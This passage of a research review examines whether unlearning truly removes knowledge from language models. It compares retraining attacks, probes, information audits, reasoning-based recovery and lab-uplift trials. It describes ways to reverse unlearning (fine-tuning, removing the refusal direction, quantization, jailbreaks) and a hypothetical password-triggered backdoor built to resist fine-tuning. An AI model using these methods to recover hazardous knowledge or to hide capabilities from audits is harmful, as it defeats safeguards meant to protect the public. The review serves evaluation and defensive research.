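RTT only works if the facts in T don't help a model guess those in V, and experimenters have to check this. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so its original training data couldn't have included these authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. They conclude that the questions share patterns that help a model guess. Some of the gain may also have come from questions about the same author falling on both sides of the split. Either way, an experimenter who had used these questions for RTT without a never-trained model for comparison would have mistaken the gain for surviving knowledge.

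Making the facts independent can also mean discarding most of a dataset. To build WMDP-Deduped, Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 questions to 785, and most of the removed questions were probably not duplicates. Their filter had to be strict because they couldn't compare every pair by hand.

Some experimenters avoid the problem by retraining on unrelated text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) trained an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ordinary web pages. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 14.6% to 65.7%, compared with 66.3% before unlearning. The 14.6% score is below chance because the model often failed to choose any of the options. General web text may contain some biology, but it is unlikely to have taught the model nearly everything it had lost.

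The format of the test also affects how much accuracy appears to recover. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models and scored the same biology questions in two ways. The models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored on the probabilities of the letters A to D, but recovered much less when scored on the probabilities of the written answers, especially in models unlearned with NPO. High accuracy on V in a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't mean the model can write the answers out.

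A low score doesn't prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger note that RTT could fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, since retraining on the facts in T would then not bring back those in V. In the comments under his post, Roger describes a more worrying case, in which a developer might train a model to give hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password, and to resist fine-tuning. RTT would not recover the facts, although anyone with the password could get them. He thinks that lasting resistance to fine-tuning is unlikely if attackers have the weights and reasonable resources. In the paper, RTT with a thorough search over training settings defeated RepNoise, a method designed to provide such resistance.

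Another commenter worried about the opposite error. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap so distinctive that the model could fill in the rest from a few facts. Roger answered that an attacker could use the gap in the same way, so the knowledge wouldn't be safely gone. The objection doesn't apply to random birth years, because a gap can reveal a year only if the weights still depend on it. But in a connected story, the facts in T may help a model infer those in V, which is another way the two sets can fail to be independent.

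Deeb and Roger say that RTT can't test whether a method has removed a skill such as coding, because training a model on one programming task also teaches it to do others. Roger suggests in the post that developers could remove the knowledge a skill requires, such as the syntax of a programming language. But the pieces of that knowledge are closely connected, so it would be difficult to divide them into a T and a V where learning one doesn't help with the other.

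## How well probe results predict recovery

Retraining on some facts and testing on others takes a lot of compute, because the experimenter has to retrain the model repeatedly to find settings that work. A linear probe only requires training one small classifier. Even if a probe can't prove that knowledge is recoverable, developers could use it as a quick check if its results reliably predicted what retraining would recover. Testing this requires measuring probe results and recovery on the same models, which few researchers have done.

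### A grammar with deleted rules

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial language whose rules are fully known. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. The main experiment uses 24 symbols, and at every level each symbol has six possible pairs. No two symbols at the same level share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the tokens to the hidden symbols.

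They trained a small language model on this grammar, then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. Suppose the symbol K can become AB, CD, EF, GH, IJ or LM, and the fine-tuning sentences contain only AB, CD and EF. The model should stop writing GH, but it could still recognise GH as another way of writing K. The fine-tuning data left out the deleted pairs, but the training added no extra penalty for producing them.

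To see what the model still recognised, the researchers trained linear probes to identify a hidden symbol from the activations. They trained the probes only on sentences written with kept pairs, then tested them on sentences in which the symbol had turned into a deleted pair. In the example, a probe learns to identify K from AB, CD and EF, and is then tested on GH. Its training examples didn't include GH, so it succeeds only if the model represents GH in much the same way as the kept pairs. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

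### Fast suppression and slow drift

At the start of fine-tuning, about half of the expansions in the sentences the model generated used deleted rules. That share soon fell almost to zero, but the probes' accuracy stayed close to 100% and dropped only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

Rules close to the visible tokens disappeared from the output first. For a rule at level *ℓ*, counting up from the tokens, the time this took was roughly proportional to

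*k*^(*ℓ*/2)

where *k* is the number of pairs that the fine-tuning kept for each symbol. With *k* = 3, suppressing the top-level rules takes about five times as long as suppressing the bottom-level ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because removing a high-level rule only slightly changes the probability of any particular next token, which gives the training a weaker signal. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind this explanation hold only for the bottom level.

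For a long time before the probes failed, the model still used the information they decoded. Given a context written with deleted pairs, it predicted the next token almost as well as possible, as long as that token followed from kept rules. The model was therefore still using the deleted rules to process sentences, though not to generate them. Refusal training could leave a model in a similar state, since a model has to interpret a hazardous request to some extent to refuse it.

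Prompting with examples of deleted pairs did not recover the rules, however, even though the probes could read the symbols behind those rules almost perfectly at the time. When the researchers supplied the first half of a sentence containing deleted pairs, nearly every expansion within the half the model wrote used a kept pair.

The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate *η*, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Steps that all push in the same direction add up, while random steps partly cancel out:

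distance after *t* steps of steady pushing ≈ *ηt*

distance after *t* steps of random noise ≈ *η*√*t*

Steady pushing moves the weights a given distance in a number of steps proportional to 1/*η*, where *η* is the learning rate, while noise takes a number proportional to 1/*η*². The researchers compared three learning rates, the largest ten times the smallest. The time to suppress the output followed 1/*η*, and the time until the probes failed followed 1/*η*². At the smallest rate, suppression therefore took about ten times as many steps as at the largest, and the probes took about a hundred times as many to fail. The researchers conclude that training pushes the deleted rules out of the output, while the representations degrade through accumulated random changes.

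Two more experiments support this explanation. In one, training stopped lowering the probability of tokens once they were unlikely, and probe accuracy still fell on the same schedule. In the other, the researchers continually pulled the weights back towards their original values. When the pull was strong enough, probe accuracy stayed close to 100% throughout the run, although the deleted rules still disappeared from the output.

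A developer could in principle keep training the model until the probes fail. But random drift isn't aimed at the unwanted knowledge, so it would probably also damage other abilities that the training data don't exercise.

### Relearning the deleted rules

Luo and colleagues then retrained the model on the full grammar, starting from different points in the fine-tuning. They counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45% of its expansions, close to the original half, and compared this count with that of a network trained from random weights.

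When retraining began after the output had changed but before the probes failed, the model relearned the rules at levels two to four much faster than the random network learned them. The advantage was largest for the top level. When retraining began after the probes had failed, the model relearned only the top-level rules faster than the random network learned them. In broad terms, the probes predicted recovery well.

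The probe results were less informative about how difficult recovery would be. Relearning became slower as fine-tuning continued, starting while probe accuracy was still close to 100%. The model was giving the deleted rules lower and lower probabilities, so retraining had more suppression to undo. The probes could not detect this because they measured only whether the model recognised the symbols.

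The bottom-level rules are a more direct exception. The fine-tuned model always relearned them more slowly than a network with random weights learned them, so its savings were negative even when probes decoded the rules' symbols almost perfectly. The random network learns these simple rules within very few steps, while the fine-tuned model first has to undo its suppression of them.

These relearning results come from a single run, and the random network is a poor baseline for a model that never learned the deleted rules, because it has to learn the kept rules too. A network trained from the start on only the kept rules would be a fairer comparison. It would already know much of the grammar, so the fine-tuned model's savings on the upper levels would probably be smaller. It would also have learned to give the deleted pairs very low probabilities, so it might learn the bottom-level rules no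 faster than the fine-tuned model relearns them.

### Losing and regaining French

Luo and colleagues used a better baseline in an experiment with real languages. They trained a model with about 34 million parameters on a mix of English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French disappeared from its output within about 100 steps.

The researchers tracked how the model processed French internally by comparing its activations for a normal sentence with those for the same sentence with most of its words shuffled, rather than by using a linear probe. A model that understands French should represent the two differently. For French, the two sets of activations became much more alike only after about 100 steps, which suggests that the model had begun to lose its ability to process the language.

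The researchers then retrained the model on both languages, starting from four points in the English fine-tuning. After 100 steps of English fine-tuning, the model's French returned almost immediately to the level of the original bilingual model. After 1,000 steps or more, the model needed nearly as much retraining as one that had only learned English. The English-only model learned French faster than a network with random weights, presumably because the languages have a lot in common. A comparison with random weights alone would therefore have overstated how much French survived.

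The activations and the relearning times agree well here, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that activations can predict relearning, because the measurements come from one fine-tuning run. Other things change as the run continues, such as the distance of the weights from their starting point, which also grows and might predict slow relearning just as well. A better test would compare models with the same amount of fine-tuning but different amounts of readable information. The grammar models whose weights the researchers pulled back towards their original values would be suitable, but the paper reports no relearning times for them.

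The separation between suppression and drift also appeared when the second language was Turkish, but only in some cases when the researchers fine-tuned two larger code models to stop using certain formatting styles. None of these experiments used refusal training or an unlearning method. They are closest to the case where a developer fine-tunes a model on acceptable text and hopes the rest will fade.

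### An audit of residual knowledge

Comparing different unlearning methods avoids some of the problems of following a single run. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, tested whether information in the activations predicts how easily attacks can reverse unlearning. Their target is whether a text belongs to the forget set, which they call *Y*. They train one linear probe on the original model's last-layer activations and another on the unlearned model's, and require the two probes to make the same predictions. They then define

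residual knowledge = *H*(*Y*) − average error of the two agreeing probes

where *H*(*Y*), the uncertainty about *Y* without the activations, is 1 bit if half the texts belong to the forget set. The agreement requirement is meant to isolate information that both models contain. What only the original model contains counts as unlearned knowledge.

The table shows their results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU. The last column is not from the paper.

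| Method | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

They then attacked models by retraining them on a small set of harmless examples and, separately, by removing a direction associated with refusal from their activations. Models with more residual knowledge tended to be easier to attack. For retraining, the correlation between residual knowledge and attack success was 0.60 for Llama models, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. For removing the direction, it was 0.45, 0.56 and 0.51, respectively. A standard test uses only a model's output probabilities to judge whether it had trained on a text. Its results correlated less strongly with attack success in all six comparisons (0.24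 to 0.51).

A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in attack success, and 0.45 for about a fifth. Correlations of this size would make the audit useful for choosing which models to examine further, but not for declaring a model safe.

The paper also doesn't state how many data points the correlations are based on. The analysis covers three model families and includes only models with up to seven billion parameters. Elsewhere, the paper reports on just one model within that limit from each family. With five unlearning methods and two benchmarks, that would make ten unlearned models per family. But a correlation of 0.45, which the paper marks as significant, needs about 20 independent data points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The analysis must therefore have included models that the paper doesn't list, or several measurements of the same model, which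 would not be independent.

The paper defines unlearned and residual knowledge so that they add up to the information in the original model. If every method started from the same original model, the sum should be the same in each row of the table, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. Estimation error may explain this, but then the error differs systematically between methods, and part of the residual-knowledge ranking may reflect that error.

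On TOFU, Goel and colleagues report a score of 0.002 bits for a model retrained without the forget set. This seems reassuring at first, but it is hard to see why the retrained model would have almost no information in common with the original. The original had learned about all the authors, and in the paper's examples the texts outside the forget set are questions about the authors it should keep. Any information in the original's activations about membership of the forget set therefore probably comes largely from the text, such as the authors' names, and the retrained model reads the same names.

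Most importantly, the audit measures whether a model's activations distinguish the texts it was trained to forget from other texts, not whether they contain the answers. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about certain authors has to distinguish those authors from others, so its activations could reveal which questions are about them even if the facts were gone.

### Training a model against probes

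If readable information makes knowledge easier to recover, reducing that information should make recovery harder. PARS, a method Reisizadeh and colleagues designed to make answer-writing probes fail, provides a partial test. They briefly fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of the forget set, then measured how much of the set came back. The table shows how well the models continued MUSE news articles word for word and answered questions about the news.

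| Method | Verbatim recall before relearning | After | Answers to questions before relearning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS had the lowest scores after relearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues state that it reduced verbatim recall by 61% and question answering by 19% compared with SAM, a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning, but their table doesn't support those figures. On verbatim recall, PARS scored 26.8 and SAM scored 41.3, a reduction of about 35%. On question answering, PARS scored 45.3 and SAM scored 50.1, a reduction of about 10%.

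NPO is the more informative comparison, because PARS uses the same forgetting objective and adds only the term for the probes. The differences between PARS and NPO are almost the same as those between PARS and SAM, so the extra term seems to have made the articles harder to bring back. It had no such effect on TOFU. NPO scored 18.6 before relearning and PARS scored 13.0, but both reached 20.4 afterwards, so the PARS model regained more.

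These tests don't separate recovery from new learning. The model's verbatim score was 56.3 before unlearning. After relearning, the models unlearned with gradient difference and SimNPO scored 73.2 and 78.9, which they could only have reached by learning more of the text from the retraining data. PARS may have slowed the learning of those articles instead of removing what the model knew about them. Training an untrained copy of LLaMA2-7B on the same articles would help distinguish these explanations.

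The extra term may also have done more than hide information from probes. On TOFU, a measure of the probability the model assigns to the forgotten text, relative to other possible text, was −1.8 before unlearning and −3.6 after NPO, but −104.6 after PARS. In the grammar experiment, lowering the probability of deleted rules slowed relearning without affecting the probes, and it could have slowed relearning here too.

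Much of the knowledge also remained available without retraining. The researchers sampled many answers to the MUSE news questions and scored the worst leak expected among 64 of them. The score was 80.6 for PARS, 90.9 for NPO and 96.4 for the original model. PARS therefore reduced this form of recovery only modestly, although the scores overstate how much knowledge each model has, because 64 attempts give it many chances to produce a correct answer by luck.

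### A failed probe followed by recovery

The mismatch between probe results and recovery is clearest for the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues' linear probes did little better than guessing on this model, but RTT restored most of its lost accuracy. Li's team and Deeb and Roger may not have tested the same copy, and they used different selections of WMDP questions, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Deeb and Roger also point out that hand-written jailbreaks can extract knowledge from RMU models, so retraining isn't the only way to recover it.

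Luo and colleagues suggest that when a language model's suppressed knowledge returns, the model has undergone fast suppression but slow drift has not yet erased the knowledge. That may be true of methods that act on the output, but RMU acts on the activations, so it can make a probe fail immediately. In the grammar model, the probes failed because the network had gradually lost its representation of the deleted rules. A failed probe can therefore mean that a model has lost the information or only scrambled it.

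Results for RMU also show a weakness in the information audit. Goel and colleagues found the least residual knowledge in RMU models in all three families, and the second most in models unlearned with gradient difference. But when Deeb and Roger tested the methods on fine-tuned birthdays, RMU failed to remove the facts and gradient difference seemed to succeed. The two studies used different facts and models, and Guo and colleagues got a worse result for gradient difference. Still, a developer who chose the method with the best audit score would have picked RMU, which consistently failed to remove facts.

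### Comparing the two outcomes

The table compares probe results with recovery. "Recovered" means that the knowledge returned much more easily than a model that never had it could learn it, or that retraining brought back facts that the retraining data could not have taught.

| | Knowledge recovered | Knowledge not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | Luo and colleagues: grammar rules at levels two to four, before the representations decayed. Jain and colleagues: counting the letter *a* | No clear case. The closest is the bottom-level grammar rules, which the model relearned more slowly than a random network learned them |
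| **Probe fails** | RMU: linear probes near chance, but RTT recovered most of the lost accuracy | Luo and colleagues: grammar rules at levels two and three, after the representations decayed |

A probe gives a correct warning when it decodes the knowledge and the knowledge then returns. This result is expected if decodability shows that the capability survives, but both studies that found it used small models and artificial tasks.

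A probe result is a false alarm if the probe can decode an answer that nobody can recover from the model. The bottom-level rules are not quite an example, because the model did relearn them and a fairer baseline might remove its disadvantage. A convincing example would also need several different recovery methods to fail.

The RMU result is falsely reassuring, which is the most serious error for anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights. The result depends on the type of probe, because Reisizadeh and colleagues did find hazardous content in an RMU model using answer-writing probes.

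When both the probe and the recovery attack fail, the result is consistent with removal, but a different attack might still succeed. Other results nearly fit this case, but each lacks one of the two measurements. A probe on an image classifier unlearned with SCRUB scored about the same as one on a retrained network, but the experimenters did not test whether the class would return unusually quickly. Deeb and Roger could not recover the birthdays with RTT after gradient difference, but they didn't run probes on that model.

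Plantinga and colleagues' speech models fall between the columns, because the trace of German that the probes found made relearning only slightly faster.

The value of a probe also depends on how often unlearning fails. For knowledge from pretraining, RTT recovered most of the lost accuracy with every method in Deeb and Roger's main experiments, so an auditor who always predicted recovery would have been right without using a probe. Suppose that knowledge is recoverable in 90 of 100 unlearned models, and that a probe succeeds on 60 of those 90 and on one of the other 10. A successful probe then raises the chance that the knowledge is recoverable from 90% to 98% (60 out of 61), and a failed probe lowers it to 77% (30 out of 39). Both results are informative, but a failed probe falls far short of showing that a model is safe.

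Nobody has measured the real rates on a large set of unlearned language models. A more practical experiment would compare individual questions within one model. The experimenter would record which answers in V a probe can read after unlearning, then apply RTT and see which the model gets right. If the readable answers recovered more often than the unreadable ones, after allowing for how easy each question is to guess, the probe would predict which facts recover. If both kinds recovered equally often, the probe's score would only be a rough description of the model as a whole.

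## From recovered answers to a working capability

Even if a probe could predict exactly which answers retraining would bring back, they would still only be answers to test questions. The argument's fourth premise is that answering such questions amounts to having the capability. The experiments have asked quite different things of a model under the name of "answering". In order of difficulty, a model might have to:

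- choose the right answer from a list;
- state the fact when nobody supplies the options;
- combine it with other facts to reach a conclusion;
- use it to carry out a task, or to help somebody carry one out.

| What the model has to do | Experiments that measure it |
|---|---|
| Choose from a list | Most linear probes, steering on WMDP, and RTT as Deeb and Roger ran it |
| State a fact | The answer-writing probes of Reisizadeh and colleagues, steering on TOFU, and relearning of invented authors' names |
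| Combine facts | None of these experiments tests it separately |
| Carry out a task | Relearning of harmless skills, such as counting letters or transcribing German |

Nearly all the evidence on hazardous knowledge is in the first two rows. RTT can't be used for the last row, because training a model on part of a skill also teaches it the rest.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

Multiple-choice questions mainly test whether a model can rank or check supplied answers, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out. This can take little knowledge. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" and the options are Ouagadougou, Oslo, Lima and Hanoi. A model that knows the capitals of Norway, Peru and Vietnam can choose correctly by elimination, even if it knows nothing about Burkina Faso. If its activations encode that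 the other three options are wrong, a linear probe can choose correctly too.

Ruling out three wrong capitals is enough to answer a four-option question, but it is almost useless without the options, because 192 of the world's roughly 195 capitals remain. It provides all of the log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information needed to choose among four equally likely options, but only log₂(195/192), or about 0.02 bits, of the log₂ 195, or about 7.6 bits, needed to pick one capital out of 195.

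How much a model needs to know therefore depends on the wrong options. If the wrong options were three other towns in Burkina Faso, knowing about Norway, Peru and Vietnam wouldn't help. O'Brien and colleagues used a filter that drops questions models can answer from the options alone. A filter like that could easily fail to drop the question about Burkina Faso, because nobody can rule out Oslo without reading the question.

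The answer format affects scores on ordinary tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on 850 pairs of news questions, with and without answer options. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and about 71% right without them, and the gap was largest for the weakest model. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found faulty answer keys in 19 of 67 question templates. Removing those templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models had to compute the answer, but by only 2 to 6 points when they chose from options. Models could apparently pick the option marked as correct even when it was faulty.

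The most relevant evidence comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which studied three ordinary chat models that had not undergone unlearning. The researchers asked about 1,700 questions with short answers, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. If the right answer never came up, they added it to the samples. A linear probe then scored every answer. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

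One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The list contained two correct and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three of the eight pairs by the model's own probabilities, and in all eight by the probe.

A probe like this can improve a model's answers only if the right one is among the candidates. The three models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Letting the probe choose from the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the experimenters also added any missing right answers to the lists, but most of that gain depends on someone already knowing the answer. Gekhman and colleagues warn that knowing one answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one.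 Their long lists of plausible wrong answers test knowledge better than four options would, though a model could still reject some of them on general grounds.

Dingeto ran into the same limit when extending the lie-detector classifier to questions without options. The method samples answers from the model, both when it is encouraged to answer and when it is concealing what it knows. The classifier then chooses among these samples, so it can't choose an answer that the model never produces. The classifier also seemed to recognise something in every list, which made it hard to use the original score to tell concealed answers from unknown ones.

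### Combining facts after unlearning

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned models could still use facts in reasoning. They took harmless facts from Wikidata, an open database, and from the Harry Potter novels, and had a language model combine them into questions of six logical types. One type chains two facts, such as that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and that France is in Europe. The resulting question is on which continent he held citizenship, with no mention of France. Other types require the unlearned model to apply a general rule to a particular case, or to find an answer by eliminating the alternatives.

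They applied six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models answered 83% to 85% of the single-fact Wikidata questions correctly and 61% to 66% of the multi-step ones. How much a method appeared to remove depended on the type of question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the task-vector method reduced accuracy by 59% of its original value on single facts and by 64% on chained facts, but by only 28% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false conclusion.

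The researchers then tried three recovery methods that supply no new facts. Two change how the model is queried, and one changes the numerical precision of its weights. The recovery rate is the share of suppressed questions that the model then answers correctly. The table, calculated from their results, shows each model's average recovery rate over the 18 combinations of unlearning and recovery method.

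| Model | Recovery rate, single facts | Recovery rate, multi-step questions | Combinations where multi-step recovery was higher, lower or equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 49.9% | 14, 4, 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 47.1% | 49.4% | 12, 6, 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 14, 2, 2 |

Across all 54 combinations, the correlation between the recovery rates for single facts and multi-step answers was above 0.95. Methods that recovered few single facts also recovered few multi-step answers, and where one rate was above 90%, the other was at least 87%. This counts against the idea that recovery attacks return only isolated facts that a model can't reason with.

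The rates describe whole sets of questions, so they don't show that the recovered facts produced the multi-step answers. For example, we can't tell from them whether the model recovered Louis Joseph's citizenship in the cases where it also named the right continent. A more direct test would check whether each multi-step answer comes back only when the model can also state the facts that answer depends on.

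Qian and colleagues suggest that multi-step recovery is often higher because unlearning blocks direct recall but leaves the connections between facts intact. Guessing may account for part of the difference. There are far fewer continents than countries, and the name "Louis Joseph" suggests Europe, so a model could give the right continent without recovering the country. An elimination question also narrows the choice. The grader accepted any reply that contained the right answer, and one recovery method gave the model several attempts at each question. Both rules favour questions with few possible answers. Recovery rates for a model that never learned the facts would show how much of the difference comes from guessing.

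### From a model's knowledge to a person's success

A model that can reason with its facts may still fail to use them when a task requires it. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records a real laboratory had at some point in a project and asked them to decide what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The researchers, who work for the company that built the test, report that one-sentence hints showed the agents had the knowledge they needed. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, with one attempt at each.

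Misuse also requires a person to act on what the model tells them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this step with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models from mid-2025 with their safety classifiers turned off.

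Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The models were knowledgeable by the usual measures. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result doesn't show that the models were useless. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access also tended to get further through the individual steps.

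Part of the failure came from the models rather than from the participants' lack of practical skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as getting one planning step right. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore about 41%, not the 21% that the original count implied. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

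Models helped people much more with tasks done on a computer, where practical skill matters less. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A model's knowledge and a person's success with its help should therefore be measured separately, since one can be high while the other is low.

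None of these studies used probes or compared models before and after safety training, so they can't show what unlearning would have changed. They are relevant to the fourth premise only because models with all their knowledge intact did not reliably enable people to complete the work. Recovering some of that knowledge from an unlearned model therefore can't guarantee that people could use it to complete the work.

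### The case for caution

Someone deciding whether to release a model may reasonably reply that the fourth premise is too strict. A model may be dangerous even if it supplies only the part of a capability that a particular person is missing, because that person can get the other parts from published papers, another model or a trained colleague. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and note that experts are better than novices at spotting a model's mistakes and asking the right questions.

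How much a recovered fact helps depends on the user's skill at the rest of the task. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a task has five steps, all of which have to work, and the fact raises the chance of getting the fifth one right from 10% to 90%. A trained person with an 80% chance at each of the other four steps goes from a 4% chance of finishing to 37%. A novice with a 30% chance at each goes from 0.08% to 0.7%. The fact multiplies both chances of finishing by nine, but a trial on novices would almost certainly miss the effect.

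The METR post, by a co-author of the laboratory trial, gives another reason for caution, arguing that trials may underestimate what people can eventually do with a model because users take time to learn and others build better tools around it. It recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. A company that finds a problem later can still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Recoverable knowledge is therefore more serious in an open-weight model.

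Caution also has drawbacks. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) points out that much hazardous knowledge has legitimate uses and that removing it can have wider side effects. Missing steps may be available elsewhere, but so may the recovered fact, and if that fact is easy to find, keeping it out of a model achieves little. The precautionary argument is strongest for facts that are hard to get any other way. A WMDP score can't identify those facts, because the most sensitive information was deliberately left out of the benchmark's questions.
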